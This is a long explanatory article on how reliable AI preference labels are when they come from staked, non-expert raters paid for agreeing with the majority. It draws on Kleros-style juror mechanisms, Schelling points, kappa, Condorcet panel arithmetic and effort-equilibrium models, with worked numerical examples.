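# How reliable are preference labels from staked, non-expert raters paid for agreeing with the majority?

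## Preference labels and what it means for them to be reliable

A preference label records which of two or more answers from an AI model a person judged better. Developers of chatbots and similar systems collect many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They then use the scores to train the first model or to select among its outputs. The people who give the labels are called raters, and for the best-known models most of them belong to professional workforces hired for the purpose. An alternative is to draw ordinary people at random, have each of them put money at risk, and pay those who vote with the majority. Whether to trust the resulting labels depends partly on how people behave under that payment scheme and partly on what "reliable" means, because the word covers several properties, and labels can have some of them without the others.

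### From a judgement to a reward model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A rater typically reads a prompt or holds a conversation with the model, then sees two candidate answers. Some interfaces ask only which answer is better, and the public comparison site Arena also allows a tie. Others ask how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which rules out a tie because it has no midpoint. Most of this detail never reaches the reward model, because Anthropic, like other developers, reduced the ratings to a binary signal that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

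The label "chosen" means that a rater preferred one answer to the other, which doesn't show that the answer is true. Both answers to a question about a drug dose may be wrong, and the rater still picks the less wrong one. Lambert considers such pairs usable because a model can learn from a well-labelled comparison between two bad answers. The label also doesn't record the rater's reason. Lambert lists several unintended influences on the data, including length, formatting, flattery of the user's stated beliefs, and the way an answer begins. Some pairs also differ very little, such as his example of two answers from test versions of ChatGPT that were very close in content.

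Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the training that follows as two steps. Developers pool pairwise preferences from many crowd workers and train the reward model on them; then they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers:

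P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. During training, the reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), summed over all the labels. This raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, whatever the rater's reason for choosing it.

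The formula gives each answer one score for everybody. If 70 raters out of 100 choose A and 30 choose B, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and the 30 count as noise around a common scale. The fitted score is the same whether those 30 were careless or wanted something different from an answer. Lambert and colleagues see a conflict in reducing many people's desires to one function. They also point out that a minority of economists think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. Preferences about other people's preferences become an acute problem once a rater's income depends on what other raters think.

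### The staked, majority-paid arrangement

In outline, an operator draws a group of raters, the panel, to judge one pair of answers. Each rater deposits a stake, which is money or tokens that the rater can lose, and votes without seeing the other votes. The majority's choice becomes the preference label. Raters who voted for it recover their stakes and earn a payment, and raters in the minority forfeit some or all of theirs. A majority-agreement payment is any rule that pays a rater more when the vote matches the panel's majority, with or without a stake. No one compares the votes with an outside standard. This makes the scheme attractive, because for many pairs no such standard exists or it costs too much to consult, but it is also the main reason to doubt the labels. No published study appears to have compared preference labels from the whole scheme with experts' labels, so the evidence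 has to come from studies of its parts and of similar schemes.

The oldest related work is a set of puzzles in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). Schelling asked an informal sample of people to match the answers of others with whom they could not communicate. Told to name heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. An answer that people choose when each is trying to match the rest is now called a Schelling point or focal point. One of the puzzles uses nearly the same rule as paying raters for agreeing with the majority. Respondents see the first-ballot totals for five candidates, do not care who wins, and earn a reward for voting with the majority on the second ballot. When Robinson led Jones by 29 votes to 28, 20 of 22 respondents chose Robinson. Schelling expected people to struggle when the two were tied at 28, but 16 of 18 chose Jones, apparently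 because his name came earlier in the list.

Schelling acknowledged that his sample was unscientific, and his puzzles gave people only cues such as a name's place in a list to go on. Raters comparing a preference pair also have two texts to read. Still, his remark that "any solution is 'correct' if enough people think so" applies to any scheme that pays only for matching, and raters can use an answer's place on the screen in the same way.

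*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) applied this idea to labelling data. It presented the ESP Game, which paired strangers at random over the internet, showed both the same image, and gave them points when they typed the same word. Players were not told to describe the image, but typing something related to it was the easiest way to match. In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels. Players worked in pairs, competed for points and had nothing at stake, so the game resembles a staked panel only in its central assumption that the truth is the easiest thing for strangers to agree on.

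Buterin (2014) relied on the same idea in *SchellingCoin*, with money as the reward. He founded the Ethereum blockchain and wanted to give programs on it facts from outside, such as the price of the blockchain's currency in dollars. Users would submit a sealed number and later reveal it, and everyone whose number fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles would earn tokens. He thought this would work because "the truth is arguably the most powerful Schelling point out there". He also worried that users might collude or nudge the median slightly in their own favour. To limit the nudging, he suggested defining the quantity so tightly that most reports would be identical.

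Buterin's basic protocol has no majority vote and takes nothing from participants who go unrewarded; he adds deposits and penalties only for checking the results of computations. A later account, *Kleros* (Lesaege, Ast and George, 2019), simplifies the proposal to a yes-or-no vote on whether it rained in Paris, in which the majority gains 10% of its coins and the minority loses 10%. This binary, staked version comes from Kleros itself, a system for settling online disputes, in which people volunteer as jurors by staking tokens and a larger stake gives a better chance of selection. Kleros also extended the idea from prices and temperatures to contested judgements, such as whether a freelancer's website was good enough. Its designers anticipated the objection that such questions have no Schelling point, and replied that some options will still look more likely than others to attract votes,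 and that jurors need to be right only often enough to gain more than they lose.

*Guessing Is Not Judging*, a post by Hochgürtel and Horst Eidenmueller, calls this reply a mere assertion. If jurors expect most of the others to share a prejudice or a misreading, they have a reason to vote for it too, and the outcome "may be perfectly stable and perfectly wrong". The post argues about law and incentives and reports no data on how often this happens. But it does distinguish stability from correctness, and people often use "reliable" to cover both.

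### Four meanings of "reliable"

Self-consistency is how often a rater chooses the same answer when shown the same pair again some weeks later, perhaps with the answers in the opposite order. Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters, judging separately, give the same label. Panel stability is the chance that a newly drawn panel would return the same majority verdict. A label is valid if it matches what the developer wants to measure.

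Assessing a label's validity requires first specifying what the label is meant to measure. This target may be a fact (whether a piece of code runs), an expert's judgement (whether a physician would endorse the advice), or a population's preference (which of two poems most readers would enjoy more). The same label can be valid for one target and invalid for another. For example, a panel of laypeople may report quite accurately which medical answer laypeople like, but be a poor guide to which answer a physician would give.

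Larger panels give more stable verdicts even if no rater gets any better, so stability does not show that the labels are good. Suppose that 75% of the people in the pool would choose answer A, and that they vote independently. Two raters agree 62.5% of the time. Two separate panels of five return the same majority verdict about 81% of the time, and two panels of 25 do so about 99% of the time. These figures are the same whether or not A is the better answer. If A contains a factual error but most raters prefer it for its confident tone, larger panels will choose it more consistently.

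### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw inter-rater agreement needs a correction, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. The standard one is kappa:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of pairs on which the two raters gave the same label. "Expected" is the share on which they would have agreed if each had assigned labels at random, in the same overall proportions. If two raters agree on 63% of pairs and each chooses the first answer half the time, expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.63 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.26. Their agreement is therefore about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa would also be 0.26 if both raters recognised the better answer in the same 26% of pairs and guessed in the rest.

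Kappa depends heavily on how balanced the labels are. If both raters had chosen the first answer 80% of the time, expected agreement would have been 0.68, and the same 63% agreement would give a kappa of about −0.16, which is worse than chance. Developers can keep the two labels close to even by shuffling the order of the answers.

Neither shuffling nor correcting for chance agreement removes a habit that the raters share. If every rater always picks the longer answer, each rater is self-consistent, any two agree on every pair, and every new panel of such raters produces the same labels. Since the longer answer comes first in half the pairs, expected agreement is still 0.5 and kappa is 1. But if the longer answer is more accurate only half the time, the labels pick out the more accurate answer no more often than chance. Paying raters to agree with the majority makes kappa harder to interpret.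 If kappa rises after the payment begins, the raters may be reading more carefully, or they may only have become better at guessing one another's votes.

### When agreement and validity part

*Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) describes something close to the imaginary case, a program that played Google's version of the game without seeing the images. The program predicted the next word using only the off-limits words, which were labels that earlier players had already agreed on. It matched its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one off-limits word. The matching words were accurate but predictable, and they gave little information about the particular picture. A preference pair comes with no list of earlier answers, so these percentages do not carry over to reward models. But the experiment shows that two players can match often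 even when one of them has not looked at the item.

Paying raters to match each other can also produce stable answers to a different question from the one a developer has in mind. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) reports an experiment in which 199 people rated how socially appropriate it would be for someone to give or take various sums of money. Participants earned an extra $5 in Pittsburgh, or $10 in Michigan, if their rating of one randomly selected action was the most common one in their session. The ratings from the two places were almost the same, even though the sessions took place years apart and under somewhat different procedures. This is good evidence that the ratings are stable across new groups of people. But Krupka and Weber wanted to measure a shared norm, so they designed the payment to make people set aside their personal preferences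 and match the others. The ratings helped to predict how other people behaved when real money was at stake. They would be the wrong data for a developer who wanted the participants' own opinions, however stable they were.

How much this matters depends on how far private opinion differs from the expected majority. *On the Robustness of Social Norm Elicitation*, a later check of the method, reports that participants who stated their personal beliefs without any payment for matching gave qualitatively identical responses where beliefs and norms were well aligned. This is mildly encouraging for preference labels, at least on pairs where most raters see the same merits and expect others to see them, but not on pairs where a few raters know something the rest do not. Robertson and colleagues give the example of a player who can tell that the tree in a picture is an oak but has no reason to type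 "oak", because her partner is much more likely to type "tree" or "green". A rater who spots an error in a fluent answer but doubts that the rest of the panel will faces the same choice, with her stake at risk.

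## How a panel is drawn, staked, counted and paid

A rater who spots an error can gain or lose money by voting against the other raters, depending on how the operator fills the panel, counts its votes and divides the money. Kleros has run a procedure of this kind with real money since 2018, so it is the obvious model, although its cases are disputes between two parties rather than pairs of AI answers.

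### From deposit to verdict

Kleros runs on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it by fixed rules. A would-be juror buys the system's token, PNK, and deposits some of it in a court for one kind of dispute, such as website quality or translation. Jurors choose their own courts, so the pool is not a random sample of the public even before the draw. A token can be in only one court at a given level. In their longer 2021 paper, Lesaege and colleagues expect this restriction to push jurors towards the subjects they know best.

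When a dispute arrives, the contract selects voters by drawing staked tokens at random. In an example from Lesaege and colleagues, six people have staked 10,000 tokens between them and the dispute needs five votes, so the contract draws five tokens. Three people own one of the drawn tokens each and a fourth owns two, so four people cast the five votes, and the fourth wins or loses twice as much as each of the others. Anyone who doubles her stake doubles her chance of being drawn for any given vote.

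The designers weight the draw by stake to defend against fake accounts. George, Kleros's director of research, explains in *Learning and Improvement in Kleros Mechanism Design* that one person can open many addresses on a blockchain. If each address had one vote, people with large holdings could split them across many addresses, and the dishonest ones would be more likely to do so.

Jurors read the evidence and then vote in two steps. Each juror first submits a hash, which is a code computed from the vote, a random number and the juror's address. Nobody else can recover the vote from the hash without the random number, and including the address stops jurors from copying each other's hashes. After voting closes, the jurors publish their votes and random numbers, and the contract checks that these reproduce the hashes. A juror who skips the second step pays a penalty at least as large as the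 one for voting with the minority. Because people forget this step, Kleros lets each court decide whether to hide votes.

The option with the most votes wins. Jurors can always vote "refuse to arbitrate", but the contract treats this like any other option, so jurors who choose it are paid only when most of the others choose it too. A "can't tell" button for raters would have the same problem, because a rater who honestly chose it would lose her stake whenever the others picked a side.

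Each juror in the minority then loses her fee and, for each vote she held, a penalty equal to a set fraction of the court's minimum stake. The contract divides this money and the other fees among the majority in proportion to their votes.

A party who dislikes the verdict can pay to appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so panels grow from three jurors to seven, then 15, then 31. Larger panels cost more to bribe but also more to hire, so most parties stop appealing early. After the last round, the contract settles every earlier round against the final result. If a juror was outvoted two to one in the first round but the last panel agrees with her, she collects all the fees for her round and the penalties from the two jurors who outvoted her. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

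Appeals are therefore the only way a juror in the minority can be rewarded for being right, but someone has to fund them. George discusses a panel in which one juror voted Yes and two voted No. Backers paid the appeal fees for Yes but nobody paid them for No, so Yes won without another vote. The juror who voted Yes still lost part of her stake, because the contract settled stakes using only the last jury vote, which No had won.

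*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a newer design that keeps these incentives but changes how jurors are drawn. If the program draws a juror who is already on the panel, it draws again, so no account holds two votes. Jurors can deposit one currency and earn another, which lets the operator set risk and reward separately. A tie leads to a new panel. In Schuh's example, a client and a programmer dispute 2,000 dollar-pegged coins, and the fees for three jurors total 15. After a 2–1 vote, the two winners split the fees, rounded down to 7 each, and each also receives half of the loser's penalty, which is a fifth of the minimum stake. The case takes about four days. The founder of a pool can also require a credential, such as a dentist's licence. Schuh tests the design with calculations and a simulation of the draw, not with jurors.

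### When the case is a pair of answers

Spending four days and 15 dollars is reasonable to settle a 2,000-dollar dispute, but not to decide which of two answers is better. Kleros's guide to its Humanity Court, where jurors examine photos and videos of applicants to a register, lists a reward of 6 xDAI (about 6 dollars) per vote. At that rate, a panel of three would cost about 18 dollars per label, or 180,000 dollars for 10,000 labels.

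Raters could compare two short answers much faster than that, and George's *Parameterization for Kleros courts* recommends basing fees on the effort a case requires. But the blockchain's transaction charges are no lower for short tasks. The Humanity Court guide puts them at 10 to 30 cents per transaction on the cheaper of two networks, and a hidden vote takes two transactions. A two-minute comparison at 15 dollars an hour earns 50 cents, so the charges would take at least 40% of the rater's pay and could exceed it. Kleros has acknowledged that such charges make many low-value uses too expensive.

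A developer would therefore probably keep the deposits and votes on its own servers. It could then hide the votes until the count without asking anyone to come back, and it could check that each account belongs to a different person. But the raters would have to trust the developer to return their money and not to keep redrawing a panel until it liked the result. Accord prevents redrawing by fixing a single, publicly checkable random number for each dispute.

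The lack of an appeal is harder to fix. Neither answer belongs to anyone who would pay for an appeal. Unless the developer pays for another panel, the first verdict is final, and a rater who was right to dissent loses her stake. Schuh argues that jurors will vote for the correct answer partly because they try to anticipate the largest panel their case might reach. A rater whose case goes no further has only two other raters' votes to anticipate. A developer could restore some of the incentive by sending a random sample of pairs to larger panels and paying the original raters according to the later result.

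### Dividing the money

Suppose three raters stake 10 each and the developer pays fees of 9 for the pair. If all three agree, each recovers her stake and earns 3. If the vote is 2–1, the two winners recover their stakes and share the 9 in fees and the loser's 10, earning 9.5 each. The developer pays 9 in both cases, but a winner earns about three times as much from a split panel as from a unanimous one.

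A rater's expected earnings depend on how the others vote. Suppose again that 75% of people in the pool, voting independently, would choose the same answer, and that this holds for every pair. On average, a vote for the popular answer earns 4.63 and a vote for the other loses 1.88. A conscientious rater, who like everyone else has a 75% chance of choosing the popular answer, earns an average of 3 per pair. She loses her stake on 19% of pairs, but over 100 pairs she can expect to gain about 300, give or take 70. George compares jurors to insurers, who lose money on some clients but make a profit over many.

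A rater who tosses a coin without reading anything also makes money, averaging 1.38 a pair. The other two raters split on 37.5% of pairs, and on those either vote puts her in the majority and earns her 9.5. George wants fees and stakes under which honest work covers its cost and guessing loses money. In this example, tossing a coin would lose money only if the stake exceeded 21, or seven times the fee per rater. Schuh calls penalties of two to ten times the fee common, so a stake of that size would not be unusual. Deterring guessing takes a larger stake when a comparison divides people more. If 90% of the pool preferred the popular answer, a stake of 6.4 would be enough.

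Raters can also guess in better ways than tossing a coin. In a Kleros court that mostly decided whether tokens met the criteria for a list, jurors had ruled "reject" in about 70% of 356 cases. George notes that always voting to reject would therefore succeed more often than voting at random. A rater of AI answers might find a cue that works equally well, such as length. With stakes of 10, following it would earn her about 2.7 per pair of answers. Reading both answers would add only about 0.3, which may not be worth her time.

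The deposits also add up when there are thousands of pairs to judge, because Kleros locks a fixed amount for every vote once it has drawn a juror. A rater who judged 100 pairs before any of them settled would need 1,000 on deposit to earn 300. Many of the ordinary people the scheme hopes to recruit would mind locking up that much, though a speculator might not.

An operator can create the same incentives without deposits by adding 10 to every payoff. The minority rater gets nothing, each winner in a split panel gets 19.5, and each member of a unanimous panel gets 13. The gap between winning and losing is unchanged, but the developer pays 39 per pair instead of 9, which is why stakes are attractive to developers.

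*Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) analyses two schemes with a bonus and no stake. Every worker receives a base payment, so nobody can lose money. Under "peer output agreement", the operator compares each worker's answer with that of another worker on the task, picked at random, and pays the bonus if they match. Under "group output agreement", the operator compares each worker's answer with the majority answer of the others and pays the bonus if they match. If the others tie, either answer earns the bonus. In the model, workers who make an effort are right more often, and each makes the effort only if it costs her less than the extra bonus she expects from it.

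Liu and Chen prove that paying raters to match the group elicits the same effort for less money than paying them to match one peer, provided the group is large enough. A panel of three is too small. If 75% of the pool favours one answer, choosing it raises a rater's chance of a bonus by 50 percentage points under either rule, but the group rule pays out 81% of the time and the peer rule 63%. The group rule costs more because the other two raters often split, and the third then earns the bonus with either answer. With five raters, the group rule costs about a tenth less than peer matching for the same incentive.

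Fixed pay with no bonus removes the reason to guess what others will say, but it also removes any immediate financial reason to read the answers, so the operator has to check the work another way. For developers who ask how strong a preference is, Accord has a rule that takes the median vote and pays everyone close to it. Lesaege and colleagues had considered medians for Kleros and worried that they would draw votes towards the middle.

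### What a majority adds to a single vote

Payment may induce raters to take more care. Beyond that, a panel can improve on a single rater only by combining several votes, and the standard way to calculate the improvement goes back to an essay by Condorcet in 1785. Assume that each pair has a better answer, that every rater picks it with the same probability a whichever answer it is, and that one rater's mistake has no connection with another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

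agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two raters agree on 63% of pairs, a is about 0.755. The equation has a second solution, 0.245, because people who are usually wrong also agree with each other. The developer therefore needs some outside reason to believe that the raters do better than a coin. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are:

P(majority of three is right) = a³ + 3a²(1 − a) ≈ 0.85

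If each rater is independently right 75% of the time, the majority verdict is right about 85% of the time with three raters, 90% with five and 93% with seven. Two separate panels of three return the same verdict about 74% of the time, which is the chance that both are right (0.85²) plus the chance that both are wrong (0.15²). Schuh applies the same formula to Accord's appeals. If jurors are right 55% of the time, a panel of three is right 57% of the time and a panel of 31 is right 71% of the time. If jurors are right 90% of the time, a panel of three is right 97% of the time. If jurors are right less than 50% of the time, adding more of them makes the verdict less accurate.

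These gains depend on independence, which is doubtful when all the raters read the same two texts and may share habits and beliefs. Schuh warns that shared information and common misinformation make a panel behave like a smaller one. George also models jurors as independent when he calculates their average earnings. Kleros's appeals do not restore independence, because later jurors can read earlier jurors' reasons, according to a reply in the online discussion *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*.

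The table shows how much this matters. In all three rows, two raters agree on 63% of pairs.

| How the raters err | One rater right | Panel of 3 right | Panel of 5 right | Very large panel right | Two panels of 3 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on every pair | 75.5% | 85% | 90% | nearly 100% | 74% |
| All make the same mistake on 10% of pairs, and err independently on the rest | 64% | 72% | 77% | 90% | 71% |
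| All recognise the better answer on 26% of pairs, and guess on the rest | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Shared mistakes on a tenth of the pairs limit any panel's accuracy to 90%. They also account for 10 of the 63 percentage points of agreement, so raters are less accurate on the remaining pairs than the agreement rate suggests. Each rater is right on only 71% of those pairs. If raters guess on all but the easy pairs, a larger panel is no more accurate, because a majority of random guesses is right only half the time.

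An operator can detect widespread guessing by sending the same pairs to two panels of three, which then agree on 63% of pairs instead of 74%. Shared mistakes on a tenth of the pairs are much harder to detect, because they lower agreement only to 71%, and every measure of agreement would be the same if the raters had all been right on those pairs. To tell these two cases apart, the operator needs answers from outside the rater pool.

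To limit the number of votes, a developer might send only the 2–1 verdicts to a new panel of seven, but this would miss any mistake that all the raters share, because the first panel would be unanimous. If the raters' errors were independent, the method would give about 95% accuracy for an average of 6.9 votes a pair, slightly better than using seven raters every time.

The share of raters who vote with the majority is even weaker evidence, because each rater's own vote helps form the majority. If three raters each voted by tossing a coin, each would be in the majority 75% of the time. In the Kleros court that usually ruled "reject", jurors matched the final result in 91.7% of first-round votes and 77.9% of second-round votes. George takes the overall rate of about 89% as a reasonable estimate of how often an honest juror agrees with the community's consensus. Jurors who could see earlier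 votes, or who held two votes, would push this rate up.

### Who a stake-weighted draw selects

The Condorcet calculation assumes that every panel is a fresh sample of raters. In a draw weighted by stake, each unit of stake has an equal chance of being picked, so the results depend on how evenly people have staked. Schuh calculates how often an attacker with a given share of the stake would hold most of the seats, but the same arithmetic applies to any group whose members vote alike without conspiring. If richer raters made up 20% of the pool, held 60% of the stake and preferred blunter answers than everyone else, they would decide the verdict on about 65% of panels of three and 87% of panels of 31. If each person had the same chance of selection, the richer raters would hold the majority on about 10% of panels of three and almost never on a panel of 31.

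Schuh also simulated a pool of 100 jurors in which the second-largest stake was half the largest, the third-largest was a third of the largest, and so on. The largest holder has 19% of the total stake. By Schuh's formula, this juror sits on about 47% of three-person panels, compared with 3% under an equal draw. The 200,000 simulated panels gave a slightly higher figure. Two panels from such a pool will often share a member, and when they do, their agreement would overstate how stable the verdict would be among new people.

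Real pools also appear to be uneven. Citing earlier scholarship, *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) says that people who can afford large stakes frequently dominate Kleros's juror pools. It adds that the pools may skew towards people already familiar with cryptocurrency. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (Gangemi and Manzano Kharman, 2023) objects that selecting the same person repeatedly gives that person more power over a verdict. In the first stage of the alternative it proposes, each judge has one vote, and a register of verified people keeps out duplicates.

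A developer who knows who its raters are does not need to weight the draw. It can ask everyone for the same deposit, give each person the same chance of selection, and limit each person to one seat per panel. The deposit would still exclude people who cannot or will not risk the money, so the draw would be random only among the rest.

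## Why a rater paid for agreement might answer sincerely, and when not

An equal draw makes a panel more representative, but the people on it still earn their money by matching each other. Kleros's designers nonetheless expect sincere votes, and Lesaege and colleagues explain why with a chain of expectations. Jurors vote for the true answer because they expect the others to, and the others do so because they expect the same of everyone else. Applied to a preference pair, the argument needs four premises:

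- A rater votes for whichever answer she expects to earn her more.
- She has read both answers and thinks one of them is better.
- She expects the other raters to read both answers and vote for the one they think is better.
- She expects most of them to prefer the same answer as she does.

If all four hold, she earns most by voting for the answer she thinks is better. The other raters can reason the same way, so sincere voting can sustain itself once raters expect it. But this doesn't explain why they would expect it in the first place, and any other habit, such as voting for the longer answer, would sustain itself in the same way. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, gives the example of two players who win by choosing the same square. Any square would do, but most people would choose the only black one. Schwartzbach called it conjecture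 that Kleros jurors settle on the truth as those players settle on the black square, because nobody had studied how often Kleros juries err.

The last premise is easy to overlook because Kleros's usual example is whether it rained in Paris, and anyone who saw the rain can assume that others saw it too. But two raters comparing AI answers can sincerely disagree.

### The price of disagreeing

Take the same panel of three as before, in which each rater earns 3 if all agree, while a 2–1 vote earns the winners 9.5 each and costs the loser her stake of 10. Let r be the chance that each of the other two raters, voting independently, chooses answer A. The third rater's expected earnings are:

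Voting A: 3r² + 9.5 × 2r(1 − r) − 10(1 − r)²

Voting B: 3(1 − r)² + 9.5 × 2r(1 − r) − 10r²

The middle terms are identical, because when the other two split, she is in the majority whichever way she votes. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

A minus B = 13r² − 13(1 − r)² = 13(2r − 1)

The 13 is the fee of 3 that she earns when everyone agrees plus the stake of 10 that she loses when she is alone. If r is 0.6, voting A earns 4.04 on average and voting B earns 1.44, so a rater who prefers B gives up an average of 2.6 by voting for it. The formula doesn't include her own opinion of the answers, which affects her best vote only if it helps her predict how the others will vote. Lesaege and colleagues accept this in their 2021 paper, where they define "Schelling-honesty" as ranking the options by how likely each is to win.

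A larger stake makes dissent more costly but doesn't change which vote pays more. With r still at 0.6, voting B costs 0.6 if there is no stake and 10.6 if the stake is 50. Contrary to the premise, some raters care about honesty as well as money. If a rater would give up 1 to vote for the answer she really prefers, she votes sincerely when there is no stake and conceals her opinion when the stake is 10. The stake therefore discourages honest dissent as well as guessing.

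A rater's own reaction is often good evidence of how others will react. Suppose the two answers are equally likely to be better and every careful reader picks the better one 75% of the time. If a rater judges A better, another careful reader will agree with her 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and voting sincerely earns her 3.25 more than voting for B. Schuh similarly argues that in Accord, voting for the correct answer is each honest juror's best choice if jurors believe the others are independently better than chance at recognising it.

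The incentive to answer sincerely disappears on pairs where the other raters do worse than chance. Suppose a pharmacist is certain that answer A gives a dangerous dose. She thinks each of the other raters has a 30% chance of noticing and will otherwise vote for A because it reads better, so r is 0.7. Voting for B loses her 0.64 on average, while voting for A earns her 4.56. Although she has read carefully and is sure of the correct answer, she does 5.2 better by voting against it.

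Paying raters to agree with the majority can also suppress information when nobody is hiding an opinion. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, the raters know this, and a careful reading is right 75% of the time. If a rater's reading favours the shorter answer, the longer one is still 57% likely to be better, and another rater's reading will favour it 54% of the time. Every rater therefore does best to vote for the longer answer, whichever answer their own reading favours. The labels are then right 80% of the time, but the developer learns only which answer was longer. A majority of three raters who reported their own readings would be right more often.

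Kleros has had a similar problem with outcomes that rarely win. According to Kleros' *Uncommon answers*, "reject" wins about 85% of cases in the Humanity Court, and deposits there have become large because jurors could otherwise profit by always voting to reject. If one outcome won 95% of the time, the penalty would have to be about 20 times the fee to make that strategy unprofitable. Kleros concedes that many honest jurors might be unwilling to lose that much for one mistake.

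### Whether reading pays

The formula for the price of disagreeing leaves out the effort of reading. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) includes it in a model of majority voting in which jurors care only about their pay and effort. Each case has a correct answer that nobody can check. A juror chooses how much effort to make, forms an opinion, and then votes for or against it. With no effort, her opinion is right half the time. More effort makes "well-informed" jurors more accurate and "misinformed" jurors less accurate, and jurors do not know which type they are.

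For a well-informed juror, one of the model's examples of how accuracy depends on effort x is:

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x)/2

The model measures effort in the same units as money. An effort worth 0.69 makes the juror right 75% of the time, and an effort worth 1.61 makes her right 90% of the time. Let Q be the extra amount she expects to earn by voting for the correct answer instead of the wrong one. She gains Q × f(x) from being accurate and pays x for the effort. The first small unit of effort raises her accuracy by half a unit, so it is worth Q/2, and she makes no effort at all unless Q exceeds 2. Above that level, she keeps going until a little more effort costs as much as it earns:

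Q × e^(−x)/2 = 1, so x = ln(Q/2) and f(x) = 1 − 1/Q

A juror is right 75% of the time if Q is 4 and 90% of the time if Q is 10. Halving her error rate requires doubling the reward. These figures hold Q fixed, but Q depends on what the other jurors do, because a juror gains nothing by finding the correct answer unless the others are likely to vote for it.

The model's main negative result follows from this dependence. Whatever the payments, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. In an equilibrium, no juror can gain by changing her behaviour alone. If the others are in effect tossing coins, the correct answer is no more likely to win than the wrong one, so Q is zero and a juror gains nothing by reading the evidence.

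Raters in the three-person panel would face the same difficulty. Here r is the chance that each of the other raters votes for the correct answer, and Q is 13(2r − 1). If every rater is well informed, has the effort function above, and expects the others to be right 65% of the time, Q is 3.9 and each reads carefully enough to be right 74% of the time. If they come to expect that accuracy from each other, they raise their own to 84%, and eventually they settle at about 90%. But if they start by expecting less than about 59.5%, their accuracy falls instead. At 58%, for example, each reads only enough to be right 52% of the time. Once they expect that accuracy from each other, Q falls below 2 and nobody reads at all.

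The stake matters more here than it did in the choice between A and B. Under this effort function, raters can have a lasting incentive to read only if the fee per rater and the stake add up to at least 8. With a fee of 3, a stake of 4 would be too small, while a stake of 20 would bring the panel to 95% accuracy and lower the tipping point to about 55%. The exact figures depend on an effort function that Caragiannis and Schwartzbach chose as an example rather than measured on raters. A developer would have to find out how quickly careful reading improves real raters' judgements before using this method to choose a stake.

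Always voting for the same side is a more tempting way to avoid reading than tossing coins. Suppose all three raters always vote for the answer on the left. They always agree, and each earns 3 per pair. If they all read carefully enough to be right 90% of the time, they would still earn an average of 3, because the developer pays 9 per pair however they vote, but the effort would cost each of them about 1.6, leaving them worse off. No rater can gain by switching alone either, because one who votes for the answer on the right loses her stake of 10. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which raters collect their pay although their votes carry no information about the question. It is harder to escape than coin-tossing, where a rater loses nothing by voting differently.

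Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also prove that every equilibrium in which the majority tends to be right has a mirror image in which it is wrong just as often. Payments depend only on how many votes match, so if all the jurors reverse their votes, everyone's pay stays the same. A juror who then switched back alone would usually be in the minority.

It seems unlikely that everyone would reverse their votes from the start. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach think jurors would begin by making some effort and voting for their own opinions. In their simulations of 100 jurors over 50 rounds, every juror made the same effort and voted sincerely in the first round. After that, each juror saw how the others had voted and chose the response that paid best.

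When only the majority earned a reward, the verdicts were mostly random until the reward reached about 2.5. Above that level, the jury nearly always found the truth if enough jurors were well informed, and nearly always missed it otherwise. With payments closer to Kleros's, where the majority shares an award and the minority shares an equal loss, the change came at a total award of about 60. In a nearly even vote, each majority juror would gain about 1.2 and each minority juror would lose the same amount. These results show that suitable payments can recover the truth without anyone checking it, provided that the jurors are well informed on average and begin by making enough effort. When the jurors made little effort in the opening round, a reward of 3 produced mostly random verdicts.

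Minimizing the payments worked less well. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach showed how to calculate the lowest payments that make it an equilibrium for a chosen share of jurors to vote for the truth. When they set that share at 75% in a simulation where about half the jurors were well informed, effort fell nearly to zero. Jurors drifted away from the truthful equilibrium because winning paid barely more than losing when the vote was close. A developer trying to save money could make the same mistake without noticing, since random votes also produce a majority verdict on every pair.

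In the model, some of the jurors who find the truth vote insincerely. A misinformed juror who sees that her opinions usually differ from past verdicts does best to vote against her own opinion, which makes her vote more accurate if those verdicts were right. This helps the developer on factual questions, but on questions of taste it removes unusual tastes from the data, because a rater who learns that her tastes are rare will stop reporting them.

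### What raters know about each other

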